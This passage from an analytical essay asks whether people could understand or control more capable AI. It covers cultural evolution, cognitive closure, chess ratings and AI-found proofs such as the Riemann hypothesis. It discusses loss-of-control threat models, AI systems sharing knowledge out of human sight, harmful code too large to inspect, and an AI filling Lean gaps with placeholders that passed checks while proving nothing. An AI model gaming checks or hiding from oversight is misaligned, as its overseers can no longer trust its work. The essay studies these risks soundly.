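Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how people might lose control is more useful. In it, AI systems become more capable, some of them gain power, and people lose control over them. Writers who worry about superintelligence tend to think that very capable systems will gain power whatever people do, so they try to give those systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to stop capable systems from gaining power, for example by monitoring them and giving them only the access that a task requires. The gorilla comparison tends to hide this option, because humans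 didn't need anyone's permission to turn their abilities into power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They compare it with other tools, which have made people more powerful instead of replacing them. They may be right if the AI is helping. But the power argument is about an AI whose goals conflict with people's, and people can't count that AI's abilities as their own. People might use other AI systems against it, but this would work only if those systems were capable enough and on their side.

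### AI systems that learn from each other

If people owe their power to cooperation and accumulated knowledge, an AI that was only more intelligent than any individual person might not be very dangerous. Without tools, helpers or information, it could be as badly off as Burke and Wills. But AI systems can also cooperate, pass on what they learn and develop technology, and they might do this faster than people, in which case the cultural explanation gives more reason to worry.

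A comment under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. In Henrich's model, perfect copying reduces α to zero, so even a very small group would never lose a skill. But it also reduces β to zero, because the copies are all identical, and without differences between them the skill would not improve. If a system can't design a better battery, a thousand copies of it can't either. To build up knowledge of their own, AI systems would have to try different things, keep what worked and pass it on.

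Another commenter argues that AI can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates culture or it doesn't. Humans do and chimpanzees barely do, so in their view an AI could only do it faster. This is a good objection to the idea that another jump of the same kind must follow, but a large enough difference in speed might matter almost as much. Someone else in the discussion imagines being awake for one day a month while everybody else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed within a few waking days. That person would be living at about a thirtieth of normal speed, while an AI society working thirty times faster than humans would get through a century of human research in three years and four months.

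An AI culture could not build knowledge equally fast in every field. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations, such as drug trials and economic policies, and that society limits how fast anyone can run them. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a researcher who thinks faster still has to wait five years. This could slow an AI culture down considerably in medicine, but not in mathematics or software, where most of the work happens inside a computer.

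AI systems also get much of their ability from the knowledge people have accumulated, as every child does. One commenter suspects that someone in 1950 with the computing power and code for a modern language model, but no internet to train it on, couldn't have done much. But children eventually stop depending on their teachers, and AI systems might too if they could run experiments and build machines.

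The cultural explanation therefore implies that an AI's score on a reasoning test is less worth watching than how many systems are running, whether they can share what they learn without people seeing it, and how much of the economy they operate. Carlsmith's version of the power argument can accommodate all of these factors because his broad definition of intelligence includes cooperation.

### One case of dominance

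The LessWrong post raises the simpler objection that human dominance is a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the leopards and lions they live alongside, yet they don't dominate these cats and are sometimes killed by them. The post's author knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls the area or wipes out the animals that threaten it.

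The author calls the post "underinformed", but its examples are sound, and Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees and mice. These cases refute the claim that more intelligence always brings control, but not the claim that control comes once a species passes some threshold of intelligence. Chimpanzees may be too far below that threshold for their advantage over leopards to matter. The post reaches much the same conclusion, and suggests that humans differ qualitatively from other animals.

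Nobody can tell from one case what the threshold was. Commenters on the post suggest several candidates, including accumulated knowledge, weapons such as the bow, large-scale cooperation, and shelter combined with stored food. Humans have all of these and chimpanzees have at best traces of them, so the comparison fits every candidate equally well. It also can't show whether there is another threshold above the human level. If the threshold was accumulated knowledge, humans have already passed it, and a superintelligence might have only the advantages of speed and scale. If there is another ability that people lack, they might be unable to say beforehand what it is.

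Differences in intelligence between people are a poor guide too. Leaders often employ staff who are cleverer than they are, and the staff seldom take over. But the differences are fairly small, and laws, salaries and loyalty keep the staff in their roles. Whether similar constraints would work on an AI depends on its goals and on who could enforce the rules.

Intelligence doesn't always decide the outcome even when two parties do come into conflict. The biologist John Maynard Smith and the mathematician George Price introduced a model for this in 1973, which biologists now call the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals want something worth V. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove backs down if the other fights. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that costs C, so on average each gets

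(V − C)/2.

If an injury does more harm than the prize is worth, a population of all Hawks isn't stable, because a Dove that walks away with nothing does better than a Hawk, which on average loses more than it gains. The share of Hawks settles at V/C, the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury. If the prize is worth 2 points and an injured animal loses 10, a fifth of the animals are Hawks.

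In such a contest, a less intelligent party can win if it can't be dissuaded from fighting. A person who meets a wasp nest on a path could destroy it, but will usually walk round it. The wasps don't understand what people can do and sting anything that comes too close, and avoiding them takes almost no effort.

But this works only if the weaker party can do real harm to the stronger one, and if the stronger one doesn't want what they're competing for very much. If the nest is in a child's bedroom, somebody will get rid of it. Gorillas can hurt one logger, but not the company that sent him, and the company wants the whole forest. People would start in a stronger position against an AI, because they run the power stations and factories it needs. They would lose much of that advantage if they handed these over to AI systems.

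## Whether human understanding has a ceiling

The comprehension argument assumes that a gap between people and a superintelligence would have the same effect as the gap between chimpanzees and people. But people, unlike chimpanzees, already have language, mathematics and science. Writers on both sides base their arguments on what minds and computers are like, and they don't always mean the same thing by "understand".

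### A step that may happen only once

The economist Robin Hanson responded to the claim that future machines would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". He replied that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. In his view, a mind's ability to grasp the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. People can think abstractly, and they can draw on computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour.

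Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, quotes Hanson's reply and builds a wider argument around it. He thinks two differences between modern humans and chimpanzees are steps from zero to one: a symbolic language that can express complex concepts, and technology that each generation improves. A species with no physics can develop one that predicts how the planets move, but after that, even a far more intelligent being can only make the predictions more accurate. Likewise, biologists could discover evolution by natural selection only once.

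"Zero" slightly understates what apes understand. Kanzi, one of the bonobos that pointed for an ignorant partner, learned to communicate with hundreds of printed symbols, and the chimpanzees at Ngamba Island could tell when a clue had become worthless. But no ape knows any physics, so the correction is minor. A more serious problem is that Vinding has shown only that this step can't happen twice. There might be a different step, and our failure to think of one isn't evidence against it, since human ancestors without language could hardly have listed language among the abilities they lacked.

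Hanson also spoke only of a mind's general nature. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, considers a hypothetical computer built around an entire star. People can already calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. They know that its messages to other stars couldn't travel faster than light, and game theory suggests that programs inside it would compete for resources. A chimpanzee knows nothing comparable about a city. But someone could know all this about the computer and still have no idea what it was working on.

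Naam and Vinding both point out that much of the leap took place between early humans and modern ones, who had roughly the same potential to learn. The first *Homo sapiens* could have made no sense of an airport, but a child of theirs who grew up in a modern city presumably could. So teaching could close even some enormous gaps in understanding. No upbringing has closed the gap for a chimpanzee. The comprehension argument is right only if a superintelligence would be ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees, and not as a modern engineer is ahead of a Stone Age hunter.

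### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, denies that there is any ceiling. Some people worry that AIs could become so good at thinking that humans would be like insects to them. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives an answer that comes down to four steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other.
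3. The human brain is a computer of this kind.
4. Therefore, people can think anything an AI can, limited only by speed and memory, and technology can make up for both.

However, a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. In *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter writes that even in kindergarten he could have learned the rules for manipulating logical symbols, and in that sense could have performed any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. He would also have been slow. At one step a second, a person would need almost 32,000 years to do what a processor running a trillion steps a second does in one second.

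Deutsch also argues that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he considers the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. He replies that if a special piece of brain gave the aliens this ability, it could only be another computer, and people could attach an artificial version to their own brains.

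Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people can't reliably do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. If they couldn't learn quantum computing, he asked, in what sense is every human a universal explainer? Except in cases of brain damage, Deutsch attributes such differences to culture and interest. He compares these people to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. This explanation is very hard to test, since one could say of almost anyone who fails to learn something that they didn't want it enough.

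Deutsch also guessed in the interview that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could make the necessary changes neuron by neuron. If he is right, apes already have universal computers for brains and still don't understand skyscrapers, so they must lack the right program. People may already have the best kind of program, in which case future minds could differ from ours only in speed. The theory of computation can't establish this, because it covers what a machine can calculate and not which ideas it will come up with.

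### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property. He thinks monkeys may grasp things that rats can't, and people may grasp things that monkeys can't. Monkeys presumably can't grasp electrons, for example, but electrons still exist. McGinn sees no reason to assume that people can grasp everything real.

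A mind may be unable to understand an explanation and still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which is close to Daniel Povinelli's view of chimpanzees. It could never think of atoms, but it might find the physical world permanently puzzling. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness, because they know that brains produce it but can't see how. The chimpanzee in Tim Urban's essay is worse off, because it doesn't realise there is anything about the skyscraper to explain.

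The linguist Noam Chomsky calls it a "truism" that human understanding has limits. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) argues that the genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects the same to be true of the mind. He gives the example of rats, which can learn quite complicated mazes, but which no amount of training will get through a maze that requires turning right at every prime number. In a later conversation, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he says that "the rat just doesn't have that concept" and asks why people should be exempt from such limits, as if they were angels.

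Chomsky also replies to Deutsch directly, writing that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but infinite doesn't mean limitless. There are infinitely many whole numbers, for example, and the square root of two isn't one of them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks endless progress must eventually reach everything. But mathematicians used whole numbers to define fractions, and then used fractions to define numbers like the square root of two, so the example also shows people extending a system that looked closed.

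Even if true, the truism gives little support to the comprehension argument, because it doesn't establish where the limits lie or whether an AI would share them. McGinn's later post *Cognitive Closure Generalized* suggests why an AI might not. He thinks omniscience is logically possible but would take too many biological resources. Evolution gives animals what they need to survive, but not knowledge that would merely be nice to have. Engineers with more memory and energy available than a skull allows might build a mind with fewer gaps, though it would presumably have some of its own.

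### What tools and colleagues add

The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn confuses having a true theory of something with grasping that theory intuitively. Much of his evidence about consciousness is that people find the problem bewildering. At most, this shows that they would find the true theory bewildering too, not that they could never discover it. Quantum mechanics has bewildered physicists for about a century, yet they use it to make extremely accurate predictions.

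*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) discusses a simpler case, the tesseract, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. People can't picture one, but they can work out its properties. A square has 2² corners and a cube has 2³, so a tesseract has 2⁴, or 16. Intuition can also improve with practice. An experienced quantum physicist often senses that a result is wrong before finding the mistake, whereas a beginner can only trust the mathematics. In any case, someone who had to deal with a superintelligence would find a correct theory that felt absurd much more useful than a wrong one that felt natural.

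Boudry and colleagues also object that pessimists consider only a single brain with no equipment. People use instruments to detect ultraviolet light and equations and computers to work out the climate, though they can do neither unaided. They also divide the work. Probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, but the scientific community as a whole does.

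To show how badly a forecast about human limits can go wrong, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. Humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, so some of the aliens conclude that the species will never understand curved space-time. Humans did come to understand it, although their biology has hardly changed since the visit. The same reasoning would have been right about chimpanzees. The aliens missed that humans can keep adding to their own abilities, whereas a chimpanzee gains nothing from being in a library. Boudry and colleagues suggest that the minds of other animals may be like adding machines, whose limits are fixed, and human minds more like universal computers.

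If human knowledge does have a limit, Vlerick and Boudry expect each advance to take more effort than the last, without progress ever becoming impossible. They challenge anyone who believes in a permanent mystery to show that no combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would bring people closer to solving it. Nobody could show that, but nobody has shown that some combination will always work, either, and Vlerick and Boudry accept that they haven't proved that nothing is beyond human understanding. The history of science can't prove it because it is a biased sample, which includes only problems that people were at least able to pose. If nobody can form a concept, there is no record of anyone failing to form it.

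### Concepts, size and speed

People might fail to understand what a machine is doing because they can't form a concept it uses. They might have all the concepts but find the whole too big to take in. Or they might understand it, but only after the machine has finished. Writers on both sides often fail to distinguish these problems. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, for example, McGinn counts short memory, limited attention and trouble with long sentences as kinds of cognitive closure, although writing things down and taking more time would help with all of them.

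The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy relies heavily on the size of explanations. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines incomprehensibility to mean that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system. His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. A rejected applicant can follow an explanation that cites the two most important facts, but it is inaccurate because the other 98 counted too. The bank could give an accurate explanation by providing all hundred facts and the network's weights, but it would be of no use to the applicant.

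To show that some explanations can't be shortened, Yampolskiy uses a counting argument. There are 2^N different strings of N binary digits. The number of shorter strings, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1,

so there aren't enough of them to give every string a shorter version of its own. This proves that some strings can't be compressed without losing information. It doesn't prove that the decisions people care about are among them, and a decision that somebody made for good reasons usually has some pattern to it.

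His standard of complete accuracy is also very high. Nobody can give such an account of why a friend chose one restaurant over another, since it would have to describe what the friend's brain cells were doing. People still understand their friends well enough to have dinner with them. He also appeals to Gödel's theorem, which implies that for any consistent system of arithmetic, some mathematical truths can't be proved within that system. An AI working within the same system couldn't prove them either, so the theorem doesn't show that people would be at a disadvantage.

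Yampolskiy concedes that people and superintelligent machines may belong to the same class of computers in theory, given infinite time. In practice, he argues, people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory and could not match a machine that held a trillion. Deutsch also describes a gap in memory and speed, but he expects technology to close it. Whether people could add that much memory and speed to their own thinking, and do it soon enough, is an engineering question that arguments about universal computers can't settle.

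A proof from 2016 shows that an argument can be too long for people to follow even when its concepts are easy. Some trios of whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, satisfy the equation a² + b² = c². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no such trio is all one colour. Using a computer, they found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. A schoolchild can understand the question, but the proof took up about 200 terabytes, which is too much for anyone to read.

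People can lose control in a similar way when there is too much to check. Suppose an AI writes ten million lines of code, one of which is harmful, and inspectors have time to read 10,000 lines chosen at random. They have a 0.1% chance of reading the harmful line, even if any inspector would recognise it immediately.

Speed can limit human understanding even when people can grasp every concept involved, as they can with share trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour, with trading programs doing much of the buying and selling. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their full explanation, which was too late to help anyone who had sold at the bottom.

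So people could lose control of an AI even if they were capable of understanding its every thought. But lacking a concept doesn't always mean losing control. Someone who has never heard of electrons can still unplug a machine, unless the machine has made this impossible.

### Chess and the width of the human range

In some versions of the staircase, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein stands on nearly the same step, with a very long way up from there. Vinding tests this picture on chess, because chess players have numerical ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score per game of

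1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A beginner has a rating of about 300 and an expert one of 2,000 to 2,199. The highest that any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have a rating of around 3,600.

This puts the best human about 700 points below perfect play. The formula gives 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or about 0.017, so Carlsen at his peak could expect to score just under 2%. A beginner is roughly 2,500 points below the champion and could expect to score less than one in a million against him. Measured this way, people cover most of the scale, and the champion is about as far from perfection as an expert is from the champion. The history of chess computers is consistent with this. They first beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, when they had about a million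 times more computing power.

The assumed ceiling of 3,600 now looks doubtful. Enthusiasts who run matches between chess programs rate the best ones around or above that figure, and new versions keep beating old ones. These ratings aren't directly comparable with Carlsen's, because they come almost entirely from games between programs. But if perfect play is really 1,000 points above the best human, that player's expected score against it would fall to about 0.3%, and the distance from beginner to champion would still be two and a half times the distance from champion to perfect play. Vinding's conclusion about the human range therefore doesn't depend on the exact ceiling.

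Draws are a bigger problem for it. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a player who rarely loses can't be rated far below any opponent, however good. A person who drew one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest would be rated only about 510 points lower. The effect is greater among the strongest programs. If two of them draw 98 games out of 100 and the better one wins the other two, it scores 51%, which makes it just 7 points stronger. It might calculate much further ahead than its opponent and still rarely win. The top of the scale may therefore look short because of how chess is scored, rather than because there is little left to know about the game.

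Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible result. In science or business, people can invent a new instrument or product, which is more like adding a piece to the board, and nobody knows what a perfect score would be. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game and uses it only to question the idea that human abilities cover a narrow range, and it is a good example for that purpose. It is weaker evidence about understanding, since players can study an engine's moves afterwards and learn from them. It is also no reassurance about power, because a player with a 700-point lead wins almost every game, even though 700 points may be a small part of the scale.

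### Strange intelligence

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, other critics reject the staircase altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the philosopher Susan Schneider's doubt that AI will progress in a straight line from narrow skills through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Because there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they think any single score for intelligence is arbitrary.

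Suppose a person scores 9 out of 10 for handling unfamiliar objects and 3 for remembering text, while a machine scores 4 and 10. If both skills count equally, the machine has the higher average, 7 to 6. If handling objects counts double, the person has the higher average, 7 to 6. Neither weighting is the correct one, and a real comparison would involve thousands of skills.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways people don't, sometimes within a single field. They discuss image-recognition programs that are usually reliable but misidentify a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand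 nothing, since a human would never confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. But people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from those that humans lack general intelligence.

If this is right, intelligence doesn't come in levels that can be counted, but superintelligence may still be possible. A machine that did better than people at every task would rank above them however the tasks were weighted, and only the size of its lead would be arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this kind of machine is much less likely than one that far exceeds people in some areas and falls short in others. A machine with such uneven abilities could still be dangerous.

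Strangeness is another reason to expect AI to be hard to understand. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that people struggle to understand even the goals of an octopus, because it lives so differently, though few people would put octopuses on a higher cognitive step than humans. An AI shares no evolutionary history with people. But this kind of difficulty doesn't amount to cognitive closure. Pfungst used controlled tests to find out what Hans was doing, without having to think like a horse, and researchers can run the same kind of tests on a program.

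## What people have managed to understand of superhuman AI

AI already outperforms the best people in a few fields, and these provide direct evidence of how well people understand it. Chess and Go experts have tried to learn ideas that only a program had, and mathematicians are now trying to follow proofs that no person would have found alone.

### Chess and Go

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for unfamiliar chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. The program also searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers looked for another list, v, that gave the good continuations higher scores than the poor ones:

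v · z(good) ≥ v · z(poor),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. They favoured lists made up mostly of zeros, which depend on only a few of the network's numbers. Each list they found counted as a concept, and nobody had to name it beforehand.

They then kept only the concepts that passed two tests, one for whether a concept could be taught and one for whether it was new. In the first, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that usually chose other moves on positions that illustrated the concept. The concept passed if the weaker version then did better on other positions of the same kind. In the second, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on games between strong human players, and the concept passed if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. The test for novelty measures what people have played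 rather than what they know, since a grandmaster may have thought of an idea and rejected it.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations without any explanation in words, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. The journal PNAS published a version of the study in 2025.

With only four players, all of them would improve by chance one time in sixteen if each was as likely to get worse as to get better. They may also have improved just by warming up, and no comparison group practised on other positions to rule this out. The filter for teachability matters more for the comprehension argument, because it removed any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn. The study is therefore some evidence that people can learn a portion of AlphaZero's concepts, but it can't show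 how large that portion is.

The evidence from Go covers many more players. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before.

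Some of this improvement may be memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most in the opening, where the same positions recur and a player can copy the program's move without knowing why it is good. But Shin's result for new moves is hard to explain by copying alone.

People have also learned to exploit a weakness in a superhuman Go program. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found that KataGo often fails to detect when an opponent is slowly encircling one of its groups. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned this tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. He needed a machine to find the weakness, but he could then understand it well enough to exploit it.

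### Proofs that experts can explain

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and arranging them as two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. For large numbers of points, the model found arrangements with more pairs than Erdős's conjectured limit, using methods from algebraic number theory, a field developed for different purposes. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), nine mathematicians verified the argument and put it into terms their colleagues could follow, in a paper published the same day.

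Experts have also worked through the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about quantum computers. The research system of the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof by running an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that most known dramatic quantum speed-ups depend on a pattern in the input that random data almost never contain.

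The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is, roughly, how much the value changes on average when someone flips that variable. The proof shows that if the polynomial varies by a reasonable amount, at least one variable has an influence of about

1/d⁶

or more, however many variables there are. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate a quantum one on most random inputs when the question has a yes-or-no answer. It reads the most influential bit, then the most influential of those that remain, and continues until the answer hardly varies.

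Scott Aaronson had not yet understood the AI's proof of the conjecture he made with Andris Ambainis when he wrote about it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing the proof anyway. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified it, and other experts have gone through it and understood it.

Four of those experts explain the argument in Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. They divide it into four main steps and relate each to earlier research. They also prove a weaker bound than the original to make the main ideas clearer, which would be hard to do without understanding how the proof works. Anthropic's public models helped them.

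The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is harder to classify. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a rigorous mathematical construction in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five outside experts, who published their report as *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, and noticed that the submission did not properly credit earlier work. This took a good understanding of the subject and of where the ideas came from, but it doesn't mean that the committee could explain every step. The committee is still planning meetings to help other physicists understand the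 result.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People understand much less of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which concerns how regularly prime numbers occur, is that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that the AI model Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

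Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. It came to about 17 million lines, probably more than people have ever written in Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Someone reading a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to finish it.

The outline is much easier to follow. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

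1. There are stretches of numbers, as far along as one likes, where a certain sum over primes stays below a bound. One such stretch might run from ten thousand to a million.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually make the sum break the bound in such a stretch, so no zero lies there.
3. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so none lies to the left either.

Mathematicians know the methods in the last two parts well. The difficulty is proving the bound, which requires a chain of about √x "theta lifts" for numbers up to x, or about a thousand for numbers up to a million. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another.

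The accounts written for people still had gaps in early December. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that Rubinstein wrote with several AI models. It reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. McBurnett mentions a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the central arithmetic estimate. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying about a week earlier that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

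So far, the obstacle looks more like length than a missing concept. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof, about 300,000 lines long. The reader who needed 16 years for the original could read this one in about 104 days. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge expects most of the original to turn out to be unnecessary.

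Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell. This is weak evidence, because Zador is not a mathematician and generated his analysis automatically. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the subject. If so, people may have to invent new concepts before they can see why the proof works, even if it is made from known parts.

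### Checking without understanding

Mathematicians can be confident in a proof they can't yet explain because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Similarly, Lean checks a proof with a fairly small program called a kernel, which tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on what the proof is about or how anyone found it.

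Writing proofs for such a program used to be very slow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

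Rubinstein tested the Riemann proof by recompiling all 175,187 files and listing the assumptions behind its main theorems, which were only Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran the proof through Lean's own kernel and an independently written one. The shorter version later passed six kernels. A mistake in one kernel could let an invalid step through, but all six are unlikely to have the same mistake.

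No other species can check human work the way people can use Lean to check an AI's proofs. A chimpanzee can test whether a branch will hold its weight, but it can't check an engineer's calculations for a bridge. People who use Lean don't need to understand the answer, but they do need to understand the question and the rules of proof, which is more mathematics than any ape understands.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that people lose something important by relying on such checks. A traditional proof contains ideas that experts can grasp and share, and in principle a reader can check it alone. They are right that a certificate from Lean doesn't supply those ideas, but "empty" is too strong, because the company Axiom extended the method to a broader family of problems within ten days. McBurnett notes, however, that Axiom's result still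 depends on three published theorems.

Readable proofs can still be wrong. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt at the same problem, written without AI, became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

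A checker also can't verify that a theorem means what people think it means, so all six kernels would have accepted a flawless proof of the wrong statement. The risk is small with the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians can state it in a few lines and compare them with the standard version. It was a real problem with Yang–Mills theory, where Douglas and colleagues were still checking on 3 November whether the definitions in the formal proof matched the usual ones in physics and mathematics.

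A formal check also depends on what the proof assumes. Park describes two attempts to formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in Lean. In one, the AI system filled gaps in Lean's library with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. In the other, a team completed the proof only by assuming two deep results that nobody had yet formalised. Those results are well established, so this isn't a reason to doubt the disproof, but Lean had not checked them.

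### Judgments nobody can examine

Most real-world actions have no such checker. Suppose an AI plans a route for delivering vaccines to twenty hospitals in 40 hours. A program can confirm that the driving times add up to less than 40 hours, but not that a bridge on the route is still open or that those hospitals should be the ones to get the vaccines. For a trade policy or a military plan, a program could check much less of the decision.

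Park warns that institutions are starting to delegate such decisions to systems whose reasoning nobody can fully examine. A system that is right often enough can become indispensable before anyone understands it. People already rely on doctors and engineers whose reasoning they can't follow, but another doctor or engineer usually can. If no one could examine an AI's reasoning, its users could rely only on its record of success, as animals rely on a regularity when they flee from cars at a distance that has always been safe.

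Park proposes requiring AI systems to state the claims on which an important decision depends in a form that machines can check. He accepts that this would not be enough, because a valid proof can still start from false premises or pursue the wrong objective. But inspectors could then concentrate on the premises and the objective, and let machines check the reasoning.

### Distinctions without a human name

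People might find some of what happens inside an AI hard to describe even if they could examine all of it. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations and distinguish them from ideas that people would probably never have thought of but can understand once shown them. The AlphaZero concepts that the grandmasters learned seem to be of the second kind.

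Pierucci and colleagues also separate finding a distinction from interpreting it. Researchers have found a pattern of activity in language models that goes with refusing a request. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. People already had the word "refusal" for this pattern, but researchers might find another with equally reliable effects and be unable to say what the cases that trigger it have in common. They could then measure that pattern and switch it off without knowing what it represented.

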